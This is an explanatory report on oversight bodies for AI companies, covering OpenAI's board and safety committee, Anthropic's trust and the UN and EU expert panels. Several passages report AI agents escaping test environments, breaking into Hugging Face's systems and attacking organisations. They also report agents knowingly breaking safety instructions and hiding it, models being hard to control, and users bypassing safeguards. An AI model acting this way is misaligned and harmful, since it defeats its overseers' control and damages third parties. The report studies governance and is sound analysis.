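The law firm WilmerHale carried out the inquiry, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. It concluded that the directors had acted within their powers after losing trust in Altman, but that his conduct had not required them to dismiss him. It also found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. It criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without investigating fully or hearing Altman's side. Altman rejoined the board when the inquiry ended.

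Taylor and Summers, who supervised the inquiry, got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI never published the full report. On a podcast that May, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied by pointing to the inquiry's finding on safety. The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because directors who believe that the chief executive misleads them cannot oversee safety properly, even if no particular product worries them.

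In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had wanted Altman out for at least a year. He said he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Murati. The directors therefore had a written case against Altman, whatever its merits, but they did not show it to the staff who were deciding whether to sign the letter.

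### Why a lawful vote failed

The directors clearly had the legal power to dismiss Altman. They lost because nearly everything that made OpenAI worth controlling could go elsewhere.

Most of the staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without him. Microsoft's offer also meant they risked little by threatening to leave. OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft had a licence to use its technology. Nadella said publicly that Microsoft could carry on the work even if OpenAI disappeared. Investors had no reason to put more money into a company without researchers.

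By Monday the directors had to choose between taking Altman back and keeping control of an almost empty organisation. If they had kept control, largely the same people would have built similar systems at Microsoft, which had no non-profit board above it. Dismissing Altman might have changed who ran the work but would hardly have stopped it.

The directors might have done better if they had published their reasons, won over a successor in advance and spoken to Microsoft first. Some of the 700 employees who signed the letter would have hesitated. But more preparation would also have given Altman time to organise against them, and the staff would still have had shares to sell. In practice the board could probably have removed only a chief executive who had also lost the confidence of the staff or the main investors.

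### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise its board. Altman led it with Taylor, D'Angelo and another director, Nicole Seligman, according to Carrier Management (2024), so he was helping to review his own management. In September the company turned it into an independent board committee that could delay model launches, as Peters reported in The Verge. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined D'Angelo and Seligman as a member.

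The committee gained outside backing in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to stop it, but they agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

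Under these commitments the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the company, although it owns only about 26 per cent of the shares. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the agreement with California also lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, so he has no duty to the company's shareholders.

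The old board's powers came from OpenAI's own charter, whereas the committee's powers now also rest on a promise to two state officials. The company would find it awkward to remove those powers, but it could ask to renegotiate. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to renegotiate if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Most of the overlap between the two boards also remains. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

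Altman or someone he designates makes the routine decisions to release models, after a group of staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The committee can step in, but outsiders do not know how often it has. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that his committee could ask for delays until the company dealt with a problem. He would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Perhaps it has never objected to anything, or perhaps developers fix problems before it meets because they expect it to object. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the committee's decisions, with the sensitive details removed.

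In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this in a statement to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) and said that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that the company had also merged its safety and research teams under one vice-president. The dispute over the Preparedness team concerned employees, not the board's committee. In September the OpenAI Foundation still listed the committee, chaired by Kolter, as part of its own board.

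The committee could still be affected, because it relies on the company's leaders to brief it on safety tests. If the people who test a model report to someone who is also responsible for research, bad news may reach the committee later or in a milder form.

The foundation's September announcement also named a new member, Paul Christiano, who until 2021 led OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that people would permanently lose control of AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptably small.

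### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. This outside body chooses directors and does not review models. It has places for five trustees, who hold no shares in the company. Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees. Since then, according to Anthropic, the existing trustees have chosen new ones "in consultation with Anthropic".

By October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests he acted improperly as a trustee, but if trustees can move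 into senior jobs at the company, they are less independent than the ban on owning shares implies.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that its power over the board grew in stages. That power reached its full extent before Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, divides the votes among five classes of shares.

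| Class | Holder | What the holder can decide |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | Casts 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder votes, enough to elect the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share on general matters |
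| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

The trust has less control over one of its four board seats than over the others. If it proposes someone for that seat, or wants to remove the holder without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse and put the question to the employees (凤凰网, *Anthropic上市在即*, 2026). The trust and the founders can each be sure of only three seats, so in a serious dispute the employees could choose the director with the deciding vote. This seems to be why *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also calls the trust a body for good governance, not AI safety.

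Shareholders have had another way round the trust from the start. Anthropic has explained that a large enough supermajority of them can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, because the arrangement is experimental. There is no public sign that they have done so. For years Anthropic did not publish the agreement containing the details. In early October 2026 a pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such override in the company's public charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's private documents. If the override still counts general shareholder votes, it can't now be used without the support of the founders, who hold just over half of those votes.

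The trustees have used their own power, but slowly. They put Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, on the board. Another of their directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and by October they had not replaced him. Although the trust had the right to a majority, its directors held only three of the six occupied seats during those months, and loops points out that Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie.

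The trustees also cannot stop a model themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They receive advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a very capable model to someone else, and they can give advice. If the managers ignored that advice, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to overrule the managers, or replace enough directors to get the decision overruled. That might work for a dispute that lasts months, but a release can happen within days. Any effect the trustees have had on particular models came through private advice, which outsiders cannot assess.

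Selling shares could make it more expensive to refuse a release. In the Fortune article *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The founders' votes protect the company from impatient shareholders, which may help the trust when the founders agree with it but does not help when they disagree.

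### Google's council and Meta's board

Staff opposition brought down an oversight body at Google in 2019. On 26 March, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise on the ethics of its AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. Because the council's role was only advisory, Google lost nothing beyond some embarrassment by closing it.

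Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created a sturdier board. Its Oversight Board began hearing cases in 2020 and is funded by a separate trust, to which Meta initially gave $130 million. Meta must follow the board's decisions to restore or remove posts unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the board's policy recommendations.

Meta gave its Oversight Board the final say over individual posts, but not over its rules. A ruling on one post hardly affects the company, while a rule change can affect billions of posts. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily and asked it to study their effects on human rights. A committee with a binding vote on individual AI models would have more power, because a leading company releases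 only a few major models a year and earns much of its money from them.

### Designing a board that lasts

In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier divide the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and its resources. They don't recommend one design for every company. Their list is a useful corrective to proposals that deal only with who should sit on a board. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had a binding vote but no staff of their own to investigate Altman. They relied on a memo by one executive, who had drawn heavily on evidence from another.

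An article in Lawfare uses independent government agencies as its model. A company could write the agencies' fixed terms and protection from dismissal into its charter, but the people who control the company can usually amend the charter. At OpenAI, the attorneys general come closest to preventing that, since they can object if the company goes back on its commitments.

Neither approach deals directly with how the board lost in 2023. To prevent a repeat, a company would need promises from outsiders, such as a commitment by its cloud provider not to hire its staff during a dispute between the board and the managers. Few suppliers would want to agree. Competition law also restricts no-hire agreements between companies, and California generally lets employees leave for a rival whenever they like.

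Toner and McCauley were more pessimistic, arguing in The Economist in May 2024 that companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments must regulate AI. As the losing side, they had reason to blame the system more than their own tactics, but events largely support their argument. Company bodies have an advantage over any regulator because their members can learn about a model while the company is still building it and can act without waiting for a new law. To use this advantage, they need their own staff and the right to question engineers without a manager present.

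### Models that staff do not want to release

These bodies may soon face a harder test. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, and others wanted to stop training. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

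Nobody outside the companies knows whether OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust helped hold these models back. Managers may have done so on their own, because a dangerous model could also ruin a company's reputation. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which could put those models partly out of the committee's reach. The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but a company can use a model for its own research for months without releasing it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The committee can also order changes to safety procedures, which might cover internal use, but the company would have to tell the committee about that use.

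In 2023 OpenAI's employees defeated the board by threatening to leave. A similar threat could now protect a committee that stopped a release, if enough employees thought the committee was right. They have already shown some willingness to act together, since 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave that number in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee that October. They also wrote that OpenAI had just dismissed all three of them from its safety and alignment staff.

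The letter gives only their side. They denied leaking information to the press and wrote that the company had treated conduct that was normal a month earlier as grounds for dismissal. They warned that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. If they are right about this, the committee has lost some of its best sources of information just as the models have become harder to control.

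## Scientific panels and government bodies on AI

Governments and international organisations have appointed several expert bodies to advise on AI. Unlike the safety committees inside AI companies, these bodies do not depend on a company's charter, but none of them can stop a model. The American government apparently consulted none of these bodies before it stopped two models in June 2026.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to restrict Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic disabled the models worldwide. The order followed a report, disputed by Anthropic, that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get its help finding software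 vulnerabilities. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards and worked with federal agencies, and the models returned the next day. OpenAI also limited its latest model to approved partners at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare that October called the result a licensing system in practice.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, describe the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models as an act of executive discretion, imposed and reversed without any process set out in law. No expert panel is known to have advised on or made either decision. Officials could act within a day, but whether a safeguard is easy to bypass is a technical question, and outside experts might have settled it before the order or shortened the suspension.

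| Body | Who appoints it | What it may do | What it had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Publish yearly reports and shorter briefs on non-military AI | A preliminary report in July and a brief in September |
| Scientific panel under the EU AI Act | The European Commission | Advise the Commission's AI Office, ask it to demand information, and send it alerts | Suggested questions for OpenAI and Anthropic; no known alert |
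| International AI Safety Report | The British government commissioned it; countries nominate an advisory panel | Summarise research for governments | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| US AI Safety and Security Board | The secretary of homeland security | Advise on AI in critical infrastructure | A voluntary framework in November 2024; closed in January 2025 |

### The United Nations panel

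More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel. The General Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026, with no more than two from any country. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected two chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

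The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that OpenAI's agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them. The most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents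 to knowingly break safety instructions and hide that they did.

Two months is fast for an international body. The panel could work this quickly partly because nobody at the UN has to approve its findings, and partly because its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. But the panel had no power to demand OpenAI's records, and no government is known to have changed a rule because of the brief. The brief may have helped officials understand the incident if they had not followed it closely.

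### Arguments over words and money

The UN panel's preliminary report defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this leaves out the people who build them. He compares it with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and being "designed to operate" with some autonomy. In 2023 it removed both phrases. The EU AI Act restored the idea of design, but the UN panel dropped it, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio fears that policymakers who rely on the report will also overlook who is responsible.

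A definition in a scientific report does not release anyone from legal responsibility, and Salvaggio acknowledges that the same report attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". The September brief also identified poor security practices as a cause. One reason to leave human-defined objectives out of the definition is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a goal nobody had meant to give them. But the EU took much of its legal definition from the OECD, so a later law could copy the UN panel's wording without the passages on responsibility.

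Tucker and colleagues are more concerned about the panel's independence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the earlier UN body that recommended creating the panel. They note that the preliminary report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Members have to disclose their interests to the UN, but the report contains no individual declarations. It also states that "no member endorses every point" without explaining where members disagreed. Tucker and colleagues say none of this proves improper influence.

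On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies it had assessed. As the headline indicates, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. The brief published four days earlier was critical of OpenAI, so there is no obvious sign that these ties softened it. A conflict could still influence what the panel chooses to study. Publishing members' declarations of interest, as the EU does for its own panel, would let outsiders judge this.

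### The European panel's right to send alerts

The European Commission appointed its panel on 1 June 2026. The panel has 60 members, more than most expert committees, partly because the rules require at least one from each EU country. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair.

The European panel has a formal power that the UN panel lacks. Under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act*, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" to the EU or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to meet those conditions.

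artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains the procedure. A simple majority of the panel has to approve an alert and give reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and ask for changes, but it doesn't have to do anything. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. That takes the support of only a third of the members, or 20 people on a full panel, but the AI Office can refuse.

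The panel does not seem to have sent an alert yet. The European Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting, its second regular meeting and the first in person, mentions none. Members spent that afternoon planning work on subjects such as cyber risk, manipulation, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

The panel has had a small part in the Commission's first enforcement work. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, about models that had escaped their developers' control. The incidents included the Hugging Face breach and one in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from the two companies. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out, whether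 the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

The Commission would almost certainly have asked about the incidents anyway, because they had been in the news since the summer and the AI Office had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The panel may have improved the questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, a subject on the agenda of the October meeting. Even this is weak evidence of influence, because the Commission may have put the subject on the agenda after deciding to ask about it.

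On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. But the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents that happened during tests. The panel can explain how a model escaped but cannot decide whether the Act applies.

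An alert would have added little here, since the incidents were already widely known. An alert would matter more if the panel noticed a risk that the AI Office had missed or preferred not to pursue. The panel publishes its opinions, except for confidential business information, so the Commission would find it awkward to ignore a majority of its own experts.

### The Safety Report and a board that closed

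Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after hosting the first global AI safety summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and leads a large group of researchers who summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks. They do not recommend policies. The 30 countries invited to the summit nominate members of an advisory panel, as do the UN, the OECD and the EU. The panel's comments on the content are only advice to Bengio.

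Bengio therefore chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, adds that Bengio joined the advisory board of a British research programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl complains that the British government has not shown that anyone checks how these roles fit together, but he does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing. Few people know the subject as well as Bengio, so several bodies naturally want him. But if they all give the same warning, officials should not count it as several independent opinions. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the UN report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members.

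In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, along with civil-rights advocates and academics. In November it published a framework of voluntary responsibilities for developers, infrastructure operators and governments. The new administration closed the board in January 2025.

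If the board had survived, the Commerce Department could have consulted it in June 2026 about a model that might help attackers find weaknesses in software. But the board's members included Anthropic's chief executive and his main competitor, so it would have been poorly placed to judge.

### The climate panel as a model

According to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*, the UN panel aims to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. Governments founded the climate panel in 1988, it published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992. The panel's later reports gave negotiators a common account of how much warming to expect and what its effects would be. Governments were already worried when they created the panel, so they might have agreed on a convention without it, but they would have had more room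 to argue about the facts.

Agreement on the facts of climate change has not been enough to reduce emissions. The world now emits over 60 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990. Emissions might have been even higher without the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but the panel has never had the power to make a government close a coal plant.

When the UN created its AI panel, it did not copy the rules that tie governments to the climate panel's findings. Governments help choose the questions the climate panel studies, and they approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This gives them a chance to weaken the summary, and Tucker and colleagues call it the climate panel's most serious problem of independence. But a government cannot easily dispute a sentence that its own delegate has approved. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the resolution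 creating the AI panel was vague about its rules because governments could not agree on them. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel, and richer countries strongly opposed this. As a result, the AI panel can publish freely, but governments have less reason to treat its conclusions as their own.

The two panels also work at different speeds. A full climate assessment takes six or seven years, which is tolerable because the climate changes over decades. An AI assessment that slow would describe models no longer in use. Yearly reports with briefs in between suit AI better, though they leave outside researchers less time to find mistakes.

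A harder problem is that much of what anyone knows about a frontier model comes from the company that built it, whereas climate scientists rely mostly on measurements that public bodies and universities collect and share. The UN report warned about relying on company evidence, but according to Tucker and colleagues, its own claims about what AI can do rest heavily on it.

Bringing in company experts could help a panel but make it somewhat less independent. Before governments settled the UN panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a separate advisory council for industry, another for civil society, and a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group. The panel that governments appointed had four members whose main jobs were at large American technology companies.

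### What advice can do without a lever

The best argument for these panels is that they help governments with few specialists of their own. Most of these governments cannot test a frontier model, and without an independent assessment they have to rely on companies or larger countries. The UN panel gives all of them the same account at the same time. Its members could also warn of a danger before anything goes wrong, although its September brief came after an incident that was already public.

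Panels can also influence laws that come years later. The American biosecurity board's list of dangerous experiments reappeared in federal policy 19 years after the board wrote it. The UN and EU panels are now describing how AI agents escape control, and legislators who want to regulate this may start from their descriptions. The dispute over the UN panel's definition could therefore affect future laws.

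But the people who appoint a panel also have political interests. When the General Assembly approved the UN panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. China wanted the panel to treat helping countries build their own abilities as a core issue. Limits on members per country prevent any government from dominating, but they may also exclude some of the best-qualified people. Governments also sometimes consult experts mainly to look careful, as they have in other fields.

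The most serious objection is still that a panel cannot make anyone act. The EU panel comes closest to overcoming it, because the office it advises can investigate and fine companies. The panel also needs facts that companies have not chosen for it. Uuk reports that several campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those claims, such as how much computing power a company uses. They also asked it to support Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board. EU leaders hope that an American government weakened by November's elections will be more open to a global agreement on AI, though the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said it would take time.
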